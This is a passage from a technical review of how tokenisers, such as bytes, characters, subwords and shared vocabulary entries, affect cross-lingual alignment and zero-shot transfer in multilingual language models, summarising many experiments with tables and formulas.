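| XXL (12.9 billion) | 85.0 | 83.7 | 69.2 | 67.7 |

Bytes work better than subwords in small models but worse in large ones. Xue and colleagues attribute the advantage in small models to how the parameters are divided between the vocabulary and the other layers. In the smallest mT5, the vocabulary takes up 85% of the parameters, and the model uses each entry only when that token occurs. ByT5 stores only 256 byte values, so it can put nearly all its parameters into layers that process every input.

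The comparison does not isolate the effect of the unit. Both models used the same number of training tokens, so ByT5 was trained on only about a quarter as much text. It also has three times as many encoder layers as decoder layers, whereas mT5 has equal numbers. When Xue and colleagues gave the Large mT5 the same 3:1 split, its XNLI score rose from 81.1 to 81.5. They also trained a model of the same size with a vocabulary of 47,198 characters, and it scored 79.0, slightly below ByT5. The differences between units at this size are much smaller than the 7.6 points between characters and subwords in K and colleagues' small models.

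The Large mT5 beat ByT5 on XNLI in every language, and the difference did not depend on script or language family. Xue and colleagues found that subwords did relatively better in languages such as Thai and Telugu, where each token covers more bytes. If shared subwords were the main reason for mT5's advantage, we would expect Latin-script languages to gain most, since they share the most subwords with English.

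Clark and colleagues retrained mBERT and compared it with character models trained on the same Wikipedia text. They tested the models mainly on TyDi QA, a set of questions in 11 languages for which a model must find the passage that answers the question and then the exact answer. Replacing subwords with characters lowered the passage score from 63.2 to 59.5 and the answer score from 51.3 to 43.7. When the model read characters but had to predict subwords during training, the scores recovered to 63.8 and 50.2. Part of the drop therefore came from predicting characters rather than from reading them.

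Clark and colleagues' own model, CANINE, reads characters and then merges every four positions into one, so its main network works on units of roughly subword length. It scored 65.7 and 53.0 on TyDi QA with no subwords at any stage. TyDi QA includes training questions in all its languages, so these scores do not measure zero-shot transfer. On recognising names in four European languages, CANINE scored 74.0, well below mBERT's 87.8. Adding short character sequences as extra input raised its score to 86.7. Clark and colleagues suggest that memorising whole strings helps with recognising names, and that a subword vocabulary makes this easy.

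Later byte models also group bytes into larger units inside the network. *MrT5* (2024) merges byte tokens as the model runs. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict, which puts more computation into the less predictable parts of a text. Its models, with up to 8 billion parameters and trained on up to 4 trillion bytes, matched the performance of subword models. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduces H-Net, which learns where to place the boundaries during training and outperforms standard subword models. These results show that good performance does not require a fixed subword vocabulary. They concern performance and computation, and leave open whether the models represent translations alike.

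### Tokeniser comparisons in single languages

Several studies from 2024 to 2026 compare tokenisers one language at a time. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) tests them on Telugu tasks. Byte-pair merging gained little over characters or words, and did worse than both on text classification with larger vocabularies. Unigram did best overall. So the disadvantage K and colleagues found for characters and words may depend on which subword method they are compared with, as well as on the unit.

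Vemula and Krishnamurthy examined the units that models learn in 18 languages. H-Net's units matched the meaningful parts of words poorly, scoring below 0.1 out of 1 in every language. A model that learns to divide words into subwords while it learns to predict text scored from 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi. H-Net's result makes it doubtful that a model's units need to match the meaningful parts of words for it to perform well.

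*Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) uses probes to test what the vectors of mT5 and ByT5 encode about number, case, gender and tense in 17 languages. The probes measure knowledge of each language's grammar, which a model could represent separately for each one.

In the largest comparison, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenisers and tested them in 31 languages. Their main measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, where lower is better. The choice of tokeniser made a measurable difference in every language, but the rankings were only partly consistent across languages, and 16 of the 54 tokenisers came first in at least one. Giving languages with little text a larger share of the tokeniser's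 training data did not help them. When Tamil received the largest share, its bits per byte rose by 0.27. Meister and colleagues suspect that there was too little Tamil text to train the vectors of the extra tokens. All their tokenisers produce subwords or longer units, and they measured prediction and task accuracy, not shared representations.

### Comparisons of the vectors themselves

Two studies from 2026 measured how close translations are inside models with different tokenisers.

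*Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott, 2026) compares subwords, bytes and images of the text in small encoders with 6 to 14 million parameters. Each encoder compressed a sentence into a single vector. Training pulled the vectors of a sentence's translations together and pushed those of other sentences apart. The table shows how often a test sentence retrieved its translation from 204 candidates in another language, where guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time.

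| Languages | Subwords | Bytes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five in Latin script | 27% | 45% | 8% |
| Five in Cyrillic script | 34% | 47% | 10% |
| Five in five different scripts | 14% | 15% | 3% |

Byte models did much better than subword models when the languages shared a script, but only slightly better when they did not. Ziegler and colleagues infer that byte models exploit the spelling that related languages share. This would fit K and colleagues' result, since their character models had no common spelling to exploit.

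The ranking reversed when the task was to identify a sentence's topic. With five languages in Latin script, subwords scored 0.47 out of 1 and bytes 0.26. So a unit that brings translations closer together may still give worse task scores.

The experiment is limited evidence about language models for two reasons. The encoders learned from translations, so bytes may not have the same advantage when a model is trained only on separate text in each language. The encoders also had only 701 training sentences per language. Few of the 32,000 subwords can have occurred often in so little text, which may have handicapped the subword models.

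Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, studied larger models that learned without translations. They trained 39 autoregressive models with a billion parameters each, some on one language and others on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokeniser had 64,000 subwords, but the number of languages it covered ranged from two to 419. A tokeniser for 419 languages has few subwords for each, so it cuts German or Arabic into shorter pieces.

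To measure alignment, the researchers counted how often a sentence and its translation were each other's nearest neighbours by cosine. Their measure of transfer compares a bilingual model with one trained on the second language alone, after both have read the same number of tokens in that language:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{L_{\text{mono}} - L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text in the second language, in bits per byte. A positive value means that also learning English helped.

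| Languages the tokeniser covers | First layer with at least 90% alignment, English–German | Average transfer from English, four languages |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% |

When the second language had more vocabulary, the representations of translations became similar earlier in the network. The effect was strongest in layers 0 to 8 of 16, and about three quarters of it remained after controlling for these models' better overall quality. Chinese was a partial exception, since its alignment fell when the tokeniser went from five languages to two. Transfer did not improve, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

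Von Rad and colleagues also tested whether the model stores facts in the same place for both languages. They found the 100 neurons that contributed most to a fact in one language, switched them off, and measured how much worse the model recalled the fact in the other. They divided this loss by the loss from switching off the other language's own neurons, after subtracting the effect of neurons for unrelated facts. The ratio for French was 0.34 with the 419-language tokeniser and 0.56 with the two-language one. For Arabic it rose from 0.10 to 0.33, but for Chinese it barely changed.

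Longer subwords therefore made the models more language-independent on two measures but did not change transfer, the third. Transfer was measured on text prediction, and the result could differ for zero-shot performance on a task such as XNLI. Von Rad and colleagues trained one model per configuration. They tested the effect of splitting a language into longer subwords, but trained no model on whole words or characters.

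## Tokens that two languages share

Two languages usually share some tokens in a subword vocabulary, such as names, numbers, punctuation marks and pieces of related words. Researchers call these tokens anchors, on the theory that they tie the languages together. If so, a tokeniser that produces more overlap should make a model more language-independent. Experiments that remove the overlap and measure how much transfer remains have given conflicting results. In the best-known ones, masked models lost about one point on XNLI, while autoregressive models lost most or all of their transfer.

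### The anchor argument

A string that occurs in both languages has one entry in the vocabulary, and so one vector. "Paris", for example, starts from the same vector in English and French sentences. Training on either language adjusts that vector, so it has to work in both.

Shared tokens can also affect how a model represents the words around them. Suppose a masked model has to fill the gaps in "The capital of France is ___" and "La capitale de la France est ___", where the correct token is "Paris" both times. The model gives "Paris" a high probability only if its top-layer vector at the gap has a large dot product with the output vector for "Paris", which is the same for both languages. The two gaps therefore need similar top-layer vectors. The network computes these from the surrounding words, so training encourages it to treat "capital" and "capitale" alike. Over thousands of shared names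 and numbers, this should align the model's representations of the two languages, including those of words they do not share.

Sharing a token guarantees only that both languages use the same vector for it. A shared string can have different meanings, as Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023) point out in *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*. The word "a" is an article in English and a preposition in Spanish, so sharing it might bring the representations of unrelated words closer together. Sharing a token might also leave the representations of its neighbours unchanged. Even if shared tokens do help align two languages, something else might align them just as well without shared tokens.

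Shared tokens can also raise transfer scores without aligning the model's other representations across the two languages. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, note that task training in English adjusts the vectors of subwords that also occur in the target language. A classifier that learns from English examples that "Paris" is a place may label it correctly in French, even if the model represents the rest of the French sentence quite differently from its English equivalent. If token overlap improves transfer, that therefore does not prove that the representations have become more language-independent.

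### Overlap and transfer in mBERT

Wu and Dredze measured how much of a test set in language $\ell$ consists of subwords that also occur in the English task-training data:

$$p^{\ell} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{w \in V_{\text{obs}}} c_w}{\sum_{w \in V_{\text{test}}} c_w}$$

Here $V_{\text{test}}$ is the set of subwords in the test set, $V_{\text{obs}}$ is the subset of those subwords that also occur in the English data, and $c_w$ is the count of subword $w$ in the test set. For Indo-European languages the figure was usually between 50% and 75%.

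They then compared this overlap with mBERT's zero-shot scores on five tasks. The correlation was above 0.5 for document classification, name recognition, part-of-speech tagging and parsing, but they found no such relationship on XNLI.

The correlations are weak evidence for the anchor argument because, as Limisiewicz and colleagues point out, they may only reflect how similar the languages are. A better test changes the overlap while keeping the languages the same.

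### Removing shared tokens from masked models

K and colleagues did this with Fake-English, testing Hindi and Russian as well as Spanish.

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained eight-layer masked language models on real English plus French, Russian or Chinese. They learned a separate subword vocabulary for each language. In one version, strings that occurred in both vocabularies shared an entry, while the other added a language prefix to every entry so that none were shared.

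The table gives XNLI accuracy in the second language after task training in English, or in Fake-English for K and colleagues' models without overlap.

| Study | Second language | With overlap | Without overlap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K and colleagues | Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 1.4 |
| K and colleagues | Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 0.5 |
| K and colleagues | Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 0.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | French | 74.0 | 72.1 | 1.9 |
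| Wu and colleagues | Russian | 68.1 | 67.5 | 0.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Chinese | 68.9 | 67.7 | 1.2 |

Overlap helped in every case, but by less than two points. Removing it did not consistently hurt name recognition more, even though names are the most obvious anchors. In K and colleagues' tests, the Spanish and Hindi scores were slightly higher without overlap. Only the Russian score fell, from 57.1 to 54.2, although Russian and English use different scripts and share few names as written. In Wu and colleagues' tests, removing the overlap raised the average name recognition score by about one point.

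K and colleagues also trained a model on English and Fake-English together. After task training in Fake-English, it scored 78.0% on Fake-English and 77.5% on English. The task training therefore transferred almost perfectly between two languages with identical structure and no common tokens.

Wu and colleagues also added anchors by using a bilingual dictionary to replace some words in the training text with translations, changing at most 15% of the words in a batch. Average XNLI accuracy was 1.8 points higher than with their standard model, which has a single subword vocabulary for both languages. Chinese gained most, rising from 68.3% to 72.1%. This suggests that anchors can help, especially between distant languages. But the dictionary gave the model translations, so its training was no longer purely monolingual. The replacements also put two languages in one sentence, which may help by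 itself.

Wu and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated anchors, and that sharing the network's upper layers matters much more.

### Where overlap helps and where it hurts

Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the effect of sharing tokens depends on the task. They trained small masked language models on Arabic, Chinese, English, Greek, Spanish and Turkish, and each model used one of four tokenisers. Two were standard multilingual tokenisers, one built with Unigram and the other with byte-pair merging. The third merged separate Unigram vocabularies by averaging their token probabilities. The fourth gave each language its own 20,000 subwords, with no overlap except for special markers.

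They then froze the models, trained probes in one language and tested them in another. The table shows average scores for transfer among English, Spanish and Turkish, which all use the Latin script. The scores are F1 for the first three tasks and accuracy for the other two.

| Task | Unigram | Byte-pair merging | Averaged vocabularies | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 38.3 | 40.8 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
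| Labelling grammatical relations | 25.5 | 27.0 | 26.1 | 27.8 |
| Name recognition | 55.4 | 59.9 | 58.0 | 48.6 |
| XNLI | 43.7 | 45.2 | 42.7 | 37.1 |
| Retrieving translations | 43.9 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 28.0 |

The model without overlap did best on the two grammatical tasks. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because words such as "a" have different grammatical roles in different languages. The advantage over byte-pair merging was small, about one point. Between languages with different scripts, byte-pair merging did clearly better on both tasks.

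The model without overlap did much worse on the other three tasks. Short subwords are unlikely to explain its lower scores on the Latin-script languages, because its vocabulary of 20,000 subwords per language split their text into pieces nearly as long as those from byte-pair merging. In English, the pieces averaged 4.15 characters, compared with 4.22 for byte-pair merging.

The XNLI score of 37.1% is close to guessing, which conflicts with the results of K and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues. The test was harder because training the probes did not change the model, and even with the best tokeniser the score was only 45.2%. The models were also trained on little text. Limisiewicz and colleagues' sampling formula gives about 54 million characters of English, whereas K and colleagues used a gigabyte.

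### Removing shared tokens from autoregressive models

In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 autoregressive models, one for each combination of six language pairs, all including English, and four levels of vocabulary overlap. Each model has 85 million parameters outside its vocabulary, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

All the models use XLM-R's tokeniser, so every sentence is in the same pieces at every level of overlap. Only the numbering changes. If the tokeniser has $N$ entries and $O'$ is the set of tokens that the two languages may share, a token $x$ receives the number

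$$x' = \begin{cases} x + N & \text{if } x \text{ is in the second language and } x \notin O' \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $O'$ is empty, every token in the second language gets a new number, so the two languages share no tokens. If $O'$ equals the natural overlap, they share the same tokens as in XLM-R's tokeniser.

Kallini and colleagues also created two intermediate settings, based on whether a shared token means the same in both languages. To measure this, they averaged XLM-R's vectors for 100 occurrences of the token in each language and compared the two averages by cosine similarity. They then ranked the tokens by this similarity. One setting keeps only the most similar half, and the other keeps only the least similar half.

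The table shows XNLI accuracy in the second language after task training in English.

| Second language | Natural overlap | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
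| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without overlap, accuracy in most languages fell to within a few points of guessing. Accuracy in English stayed between 74% and 80% in all 24 models, so the models had learned the task, and the low scores came from a failure to transfer it to other languages. Question answering showed the same pattern, with the F1 score in Spanish falling from 52.8 with natural overlap to 7.5 without it.

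The meaning of the shared tokens mattered most in distant languages. In the Arabic test data, tokens with similar meanings made up about 10% of the text and tokens with different meanings about 7%, yet the similar tokens gave 61.1% accuracy and the different ones 49.4%. Kallini and colleagues explain that the useful tokens in Arabic and Chinese are often English words inserted into the text.

In Spanish the two groups worked equally well, although tokens with different meanings were about four times as frequent in the test data. Tokens counted as different if they fell in the lower half of a ranking, and because Spanish is close to English, that half probably contains many tokens with related meanings.

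Any overlap is better than none, as Kallini and colleagues conclude, but more overlap is not always better. In Turkish, sharing only tokens with similar meanings gave 56.1%, against 49.5% for the full natural overlap, a statistically significant difference.

### False alignment

Kallini and colleagues also examined their models' internal vectors. For each language pair, they selected the 500 shared tokens whose meanings in the two languages were most similar and the 500 whose meanings were least similar. At layer 6 of 12, they computed the cosine between each token's average vector in English and its average vector in the other language. If a model represents meaning independently of language, the tokens with similar meanings should have higher cosines.

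Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. With natural overlap, $d$ was between 1.3 and 2.5, which is very large. Without overlap, it was still 0.5 to 1.0. The models without overlap had therefore learned something about which tokens correspond, but too little for a skill to transfer.

When a model shared only the tokens with different meanings, the difference disappeared for Spanish and German. For Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili it reversed, with $d$ between −1.0 and −1.6, so tokens with unrelated meanings had more similar vectors across languages than tokens with the same meaning, because they shared a vocabulary entry. Kallini and colleagues suggest that distant languages offer fewer contextual clues for correcting this error.

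This supports part of the anchor argument, since sharing an entry does pull a token's uses in the two languages together. So shared tokens can be highly similar across languages even if the model has not learned a language-independent representation.

### Does the pull reach the surrounding words?

Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, compared the vectors of shared words with those of the words before them. They trained small autoregressive models on about 400 million tokens, three quarters Dutch and one quarter English. The four models shared different sets of words:

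- every word form that occurs in both languages
- only "friends", which mean the same in both, such as "winter"
- only "false friends", such as "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch
- none of these words

All four models also shared names and punctuation marks.

For each test word, the researchers took 500 Dutch and 500 English sentences from the training data that contained it. The word's own vectors were more similar across the languages when both shared a single vocabulary entry for it, whether it was a friend or a false friend. The vectors for the preceding words were dissimilar across the languages in all four models, and their similarity hardly changed with the amount of sharing.

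This evidence suggests that the pull does not extend far beyond the shared token, but the researchers changed the entries of only 2.3% to 4.3% of the vocabulary. All four models shared names and punctuation across languages, so the study cannot show what happens without any shared tokens. It also did not measure whether skills transfer.

Škrjanec and colleagues then measured surprisal, $-\log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$, which is low when the model gives a word a high probability. For example, in "The residents dislike the winter for the…", they compared "winter" with the control word "prison", which is not a Dutch word. Friends and false friends both had lower surprisal than control words whenever they had a single entry. The analysis suggests that this is an effect of frequency, since a shared entry is trained on text from both languages and so gets more training than an entry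 that occurs in only one. For false friends, the frequency of the word in English helped to predict its surprisal in Dutch sentences, even though the English word means something else. Shared tokens can therefore improve a model's predictions without giving it information about which words are translations of each other.

### Transfer of a grammatical rule

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi et al., 2026) tested whether token overlap affects how grammar transfers between languages. In "Dogs on the donkey play", the verb agrees with its subject, "dogs", not with the nearest noun, "donkey". Most sentences fit both rules, such as "The dogs play", where the subject is also the nearest noun.

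The researchers first trained two models with GPT-2's smallest architecture on text in English, German, Russian or Japanese. For one model, half of the training text consisted of sentences that support the correct rule, such as those with a noun between subject and verb. For the other, all the sentences were ambiguous. Both models then continued training on ambiguous English sentences. Any advantage the first model has on English agreement must come from evidence it saw in the earlier stage.

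They tested the models on pairs of artificial English sentences, one grammatical and one not, where guessing would score 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the evidence in the first language added, averaged over three training runs.

| First language | Full overlap | 1,000 shared tokens | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
| German | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
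| Japanese | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

The top row is a control similar to Fake-English. Without overlap, the second-stage English has the same words and grammar as the first-stage English, but every token has a new number, and nearly all the transfer disappeared. A statistical model of all 72 training runs found no reliable effect without overlap in any language.

Sharing 1,000 tokens was enough to restore the effect for English, German and Russian. At the start of the second stage, the English model with 1,000 shared tokens did no better than the one with none, but it caught up later in training.

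The effects are small even with full overlap. The best model scored 61.5%, compared with 56.0% for its counterpart without the evidence. On a second benchmark with fewer, naturally occurring sentences, only the English control improved reliably, and again only with overlap.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also froze the transformer layers before the second stage, so the model had to learn vectors for the new tokens that worked with the fixed network, instead of adjusting the network to both languages at once. They warn that the result may not extend to ordinary multilingual training. In K and colleagues' experiment, where the model learned English and Fake-English together, transfer between the two languages was almost perfect.

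### Why masked and autoregressive models give different results

With natural overlap, masked and autoregressive models transfer about equally well. On Spanish XNLI, K and colleagues' masked model scored 72.3% and Kallini and colleagues' autoregressive model 74.6%. Without overlap, the masked model scored 70.9% and the autoregressive model 42.7%. On Chinese, also without overlap, Wu and colleagues' masked model scored 67.7% and the autoregressive model 36.4%.

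The studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| Possible cause | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Special markers that both languages share | Partly tested | Separate end markers changed little in K and colleagues' models |
| Random replacement with foreign words | Tested only with other changes | Wu and colleagues' model with separate vocabulary vectors |
| One output layer for both languages | Tested only with other changes | The same model |
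| Length of training | Partly tested | Similarity during training in Kallini and colleagues' models |
| Type of text | Tested in masked models with overlap | Wu and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia and web text |
| Training objective | Untested in these studies | Each study trained only one kind of model |

A masked model can have links between languages even when they share no words, for example through special markers. In Wu and colleagues' training, about one input token in eight was the gap marker, which was the same in both languages. K and colleagues gave each language its own end-of-sentence marker but kept the gap marker and the start-of-text marker shared. XNLI accuracy rose by 1.3 points for Spanish, stayed the same for Hindi and fell by 0.4 points for Russian.

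Random replacement is another link between the languages, because in Wu and colleagues' models the random tokens could come from either one. If half of them came from the other language, they would make up about 0.75% of the input, each in the middle of a sentence. Autoregressive training doesn't replace tokens at random.

The output layer is a third possible link. Wu and colleagues' model without anchors still chose each missing token from a single list that covered both languages. But this cannot easily explain the disagreement, because Kallini and colleagues' models appear to do the same. Their reported parameter counts match those of a model with a single table of vectors for both languages, used for input and output.

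In one experiment, Wu and colleagues removed all these links together. They gave each language its own output layer and its own table of vocabulary vectors, which should include the special markers, and drew random replacements only from the same language. Average XNLI accuracy was 4.5 points lower than the standard model's, whereas removing the anchors alone lowered it by 1.1 points. The experiment cannot show which link caused the extra loss. But the Chinese score was still 60.8%, far above the 36.4% of the autoregressive model without overlap, so special markers, random replacement and a shared output layer are unlikely to account for most of the disagreement.

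Longer training might help an autoregressive model align its languages without anchors. Kallini and colleagues trained each model on 6.6 billion tokens and left longer training to future work. In their models without overlap, the similarity of token vectors barely changed between 20,000 and 100,000 steps, the last four fifths of training, so there was no sign that the languages would eventually align.

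The type of text seems an even less likely cause. Kallini and colleagues took sentences that others had mined from the web as translations of each other and shuffled them. The two halves of the training text had much the same content, so alignment should have been easier. The masked studies used Wikipedia, where articles in different languages cover similar topics but are not usually translations. When Wu and colleagues replaced the second language's Wikipedia text with general web text, XNLI accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average. They kept the overlap in this comparison, so the type of text might matter more without it.

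The training objective remains a plausible explanation, and it fits the results of Doshi and colleagues, whose small autoregressive models also needed some mixed-language text before probes transferred. But a masked objective does not guarantee transfer either, since Limisiewicz and colleagues' model without token overlap transferred poorly on XNLI. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would need to train masked and autoregressive models of the same size on the same text, each with and without token overlap, and test them in the same way.

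## Cutting two languages into comparable pieces

Two languages can both be split into subwords and still not have comparable pieces. Suppose a tokeniser keeps English "wine" as one token but splits French "vin" into v·i·n. The model can store the meaning of "wine" in a single vector, but its layers have to build the meaning of "vin" from three letters that occur in thousands of unrelated words. Maronikolakis, Dufter and Schütze (2021) argue in *Wine is Not v i n* that shared representations are hard to learn from such unequal pieces.

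Mismatches like this arise easily because tokenisers choose subwords by frequency. If most of a tokeniser's training text is English, many English words get their own entries, while words in other languages are more often split into fragments.

Segmentation match is the degree to which a tokeniser cuts two languages into pieces of comparable size and meaning. It can exist without vocabulary overlap, and vice versa. English uses the tokens "v", "i" and "n" to spell rare words, so French text cut into letters could share almost all its tokens with English and still match it badly. Fake-English shares no tokens with English, but if the tokeniser cuts both in exactly the same way, every piece has a counterpart. Kallini and colleagues varied the overlap while keeping every cut the same, whereas other studies vary the cuts.

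### The compression rate

Maronikolakis and colleagues needed a measure that works for languages without spaces between words. Their absolute compression rate compares the length of a text under two vocabularies:

$$r(n) = \frac{|\tau_n(c)|}{|\tau_{n_{\min}}(c)|}$$

Here $|\tau_n(c)|$ is the number of tokens in text $c$ when the vocabulary has $n$ entries, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest vocabulary, which contains only single characters. "Wine" is four tokens with the smallest vocabulary and one token with a larger one, so its rate is 1/4. "Vin" is three tokens with both, so its rate is 3/3, or 1.

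The table shows how many vocabulary entries each language needs to reach a given rate on the text of the Bible.

| Compression rate | English | Greek | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 129 | 143 | 137 | 6,189 |
| 0.7 | 209 | 251 | 244 | 17,083 |
| 0.5 | 374 | 475 | 471 | not reached |
| 0.3 | 4,139 | 2,524 | 2,632 | not reached |

The relative compression rate multiplies the absolute rate by $n_{\min}/n$ to account for vocabulary growth. At an absolute rate of 0.7, the relative rate is 0.7 × 129/209 = 0.43 for English and 0.7 × 6,189/17,083 = 0.25 for Chinese.

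To compare two languages, the researchers divide the logarithm of one rate by the logarithm of the other. Two languages at 0.5 give a ratio of 1, while rates of 0.3 and 0.7 give 3.4. The researchers compared this ratio for mBERT's tokeniser with the model's published zero-shot scores on XNLI. The correlation was 0.34 for the relative rate and 0.40 for the absolute rate, which accounts for only about 16% of the variation between languages. Part of the correlation may reflect the amount of training text, since languages with more text also tend to get more subwords.

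### The Bible experiments and the Wikipedia check

Maronikolakis and colleagues also tested the idea by training small BERT models on Bible text. They paired English with Greek, Russian or Chinese, gave each language its own WordPiece tokeniser, and trained one model for every combination of vocabulary sizes. Nine English and nine Greek sizes, for example, required 81 models.

They then taught each model to recognise paraphrases, using two translations of the Bible in the same language. Both texts in each training pair were in the same language, so any link between languages had to come from the earlier training on separate text. Finally, they searched for each English verse in the other language and vice versa, and scored the ten most similar results.

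For Greek and Russian, retrieval was best when the two languages had similar compression rates. The pattern was clearest for Fake-English, whose pieces have exact counterparts in English when the two vocabularies are the same size. Retrieval was worse when the sizes differed. Matching pieces therefore helped even between languages with identical grammar and no shared tokens.

Training on the Bible is far from normal practice, so the researchers repeated a few combinations with full-size BERT models and Wikipedia text. For each language, they chose the best, 75th-percentile and worst vocabulary pairs from the Bible test. They trained each model on XNLI in English and tested it in the other language. Compression rates are in brackets.

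| Language | Rank in Bible test | English vocabulary | Other vocabulary | XNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | best | 14,098 (0.4) | 19,789 (0.3) | 48.8 |
| Greek | 75th percentile | 7,414 (0.9) | 12,539 (0.4) | 46.4 |
| Greek | worst | 22,158 (0.3) | 6,177 (0.9) | 44.6 |
| Russian | best | 22,158 (0.3) | 15,892 (0.3) | 59.1 |
| Russian | 75th percentile | 9,752 (0.6) | 15,892 (0.3) | 58.3 |
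| Russian | worst | 6,956 (1.0) | 15,892 (0.3) | 56.4 |
| Chinese | best | 22,158 (0.3) | 43,005 (0.9) | 45.1 |
| Chinese | 75th percentile | 14,098 (0.4) | 39,393 (1.0) | 44.7 |
| Chinese | worst | 6,956 (1.0) | 81,426 (0.7) | 44.8 |

The order held for Greek and Russian, where the best and worst differed by 4.2 and 2.7 points. These effects are modest, not much larger than the variation K and colleagues saw when they changed only the number of attention heads.

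### Why Chinese behaves differently

In the Bible test, Chinese worked best with a large English vocabulary and a small Chinese one. A Chinese character usually has its own meaning (酒 means "alcohol"), but an English letter does not, so splitting both languages into characters gives very different units. Single Chinese characters pair best with an English tokeniser that keeps most words whole.

The compression rate does not show this, because it compares a text's length in tokens with its length in the language's own characters. At a rate of 1.0, each token is a letter in English but a unit close to a word or root in Chinese. Equal rates are therefore a reasonable sign of comparable tokens only when both languages are alphabetic.

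The Bible result did not carry over to Wikipedia, where the three Chinese pairs scored within 0.4 points of one another. Maronikolakis and colleagues suggest that Chinese may need more tuning of the training settings. Von Rad and colleagues, whose Chinese results were also an exception, point out that a fairly small set of characters covers most written Chinese. Extra vocabulary then goes mainly to multi-character tokens, which may add little.

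### Token alignability

Pieces of equal size do not necessarily correspond in meaning. In *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025) measured this correspondence directly with a statistical word aligner, a machine translation program that learns from translated sentences which tokens tend to translate each other. The aligner can confidently link "wine" to "vin" if both are whole tokens, but if "vin" is split into "v", "i" and "n", those tokens occur in too many other words to be good matches. The team trained the aligner on up to 300,000 sentence pairs per language pair and applied it to a separate set of translations. The token alignability score is the aligner's estimate of how probable its links are.

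They compared this score with an overlap score, which measures how similar the frequencies of identical tokens are in the two languages. Hindi and Urdu come out as distant on the overlap score because they use different scripts, although they are closely related and transfer between them works well.

Hämmerl and colleagues reused the masked models that Limisiewicz and colleagues trained. For the model with byte-pair merging, the table gives the absolute value of the rank correlation between each score and zero-shot transfer.

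| Task | Overlap, all pairs | Alignability, all pairs | Overlap, different scripts | Alignability, different scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Grammatical relations | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Name recognition | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Alignability predicted transfer better on the three word-level tasks, especially across scripts, but worse on XNLI. A simpler measure, the share of tokens with exactly one counterpart, was a poor predictor.

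Alignability also correlated with how well the vectors of translations matched. Its correlation with retrieval accuracy across scripts was 0.81, against 0.67 for overlap. The 0.81 is an upper bound, because the team computed the scores and the retrieval accuracy on text from the same collection. On another set of sentences, the correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.19. Among large autoregressive models, alignability predicted retrieval better for Mistral 7B, while overlap predicted it better for Aya 23 and Llama 3.

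None of this shows that alignable tokens cause transfer. Languages with similar grammar are easier to align whichever tokeniser is used. The amount of training text in the target language correlated with XNLI transfer from English at 0.80 to 0.87.

### Sharing entries by meaning

Another approach is to give translations the same vocabulary entry. In *Parallel Tokenizers*, Al Kautsar and Koto (2025) machine-translated the whole words in an English vocabulary into 13 languages with little available text, such as Javanese and Hausa. Each translation got the same token ID as the English word, and ordinary subwords filled the remaining entries. About 61% of the entries were aligned. The same spelling can also have different IDs in different languages, as with "burro", which means "donkey" in Spanish and "butter" in Italian.

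They trained one masked model with these tokenisers and one with a standard shared tokeniser. When the task data contained no examples in the test language, the parallel version scored 0.9 to 4.7 points higher on three of four benchmarks. The error rate in finding translations fell from 83.6% to 74.1%.

However, several things changed at once. The parallel tokenisers cut words into fewer pieces, 1.57 per word instead of 1.89. The parallel model also received an extra vector that identified the language, and Al Kautsar and Koto left its effect to future work. Its learning rate was twice as high. The shared numbers come from translations, so the model had cross-lingual information even though it read each language separately.

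When Al Kautsar and Koto instead continued training mBERT with each kind of tokeniser, the task scores were nearly the same, and each version scored higher on two benchmarks. The parallel version made fewer retrieval errors, 69.3% against 72.2%, but its closer representations did not produce better task scores.

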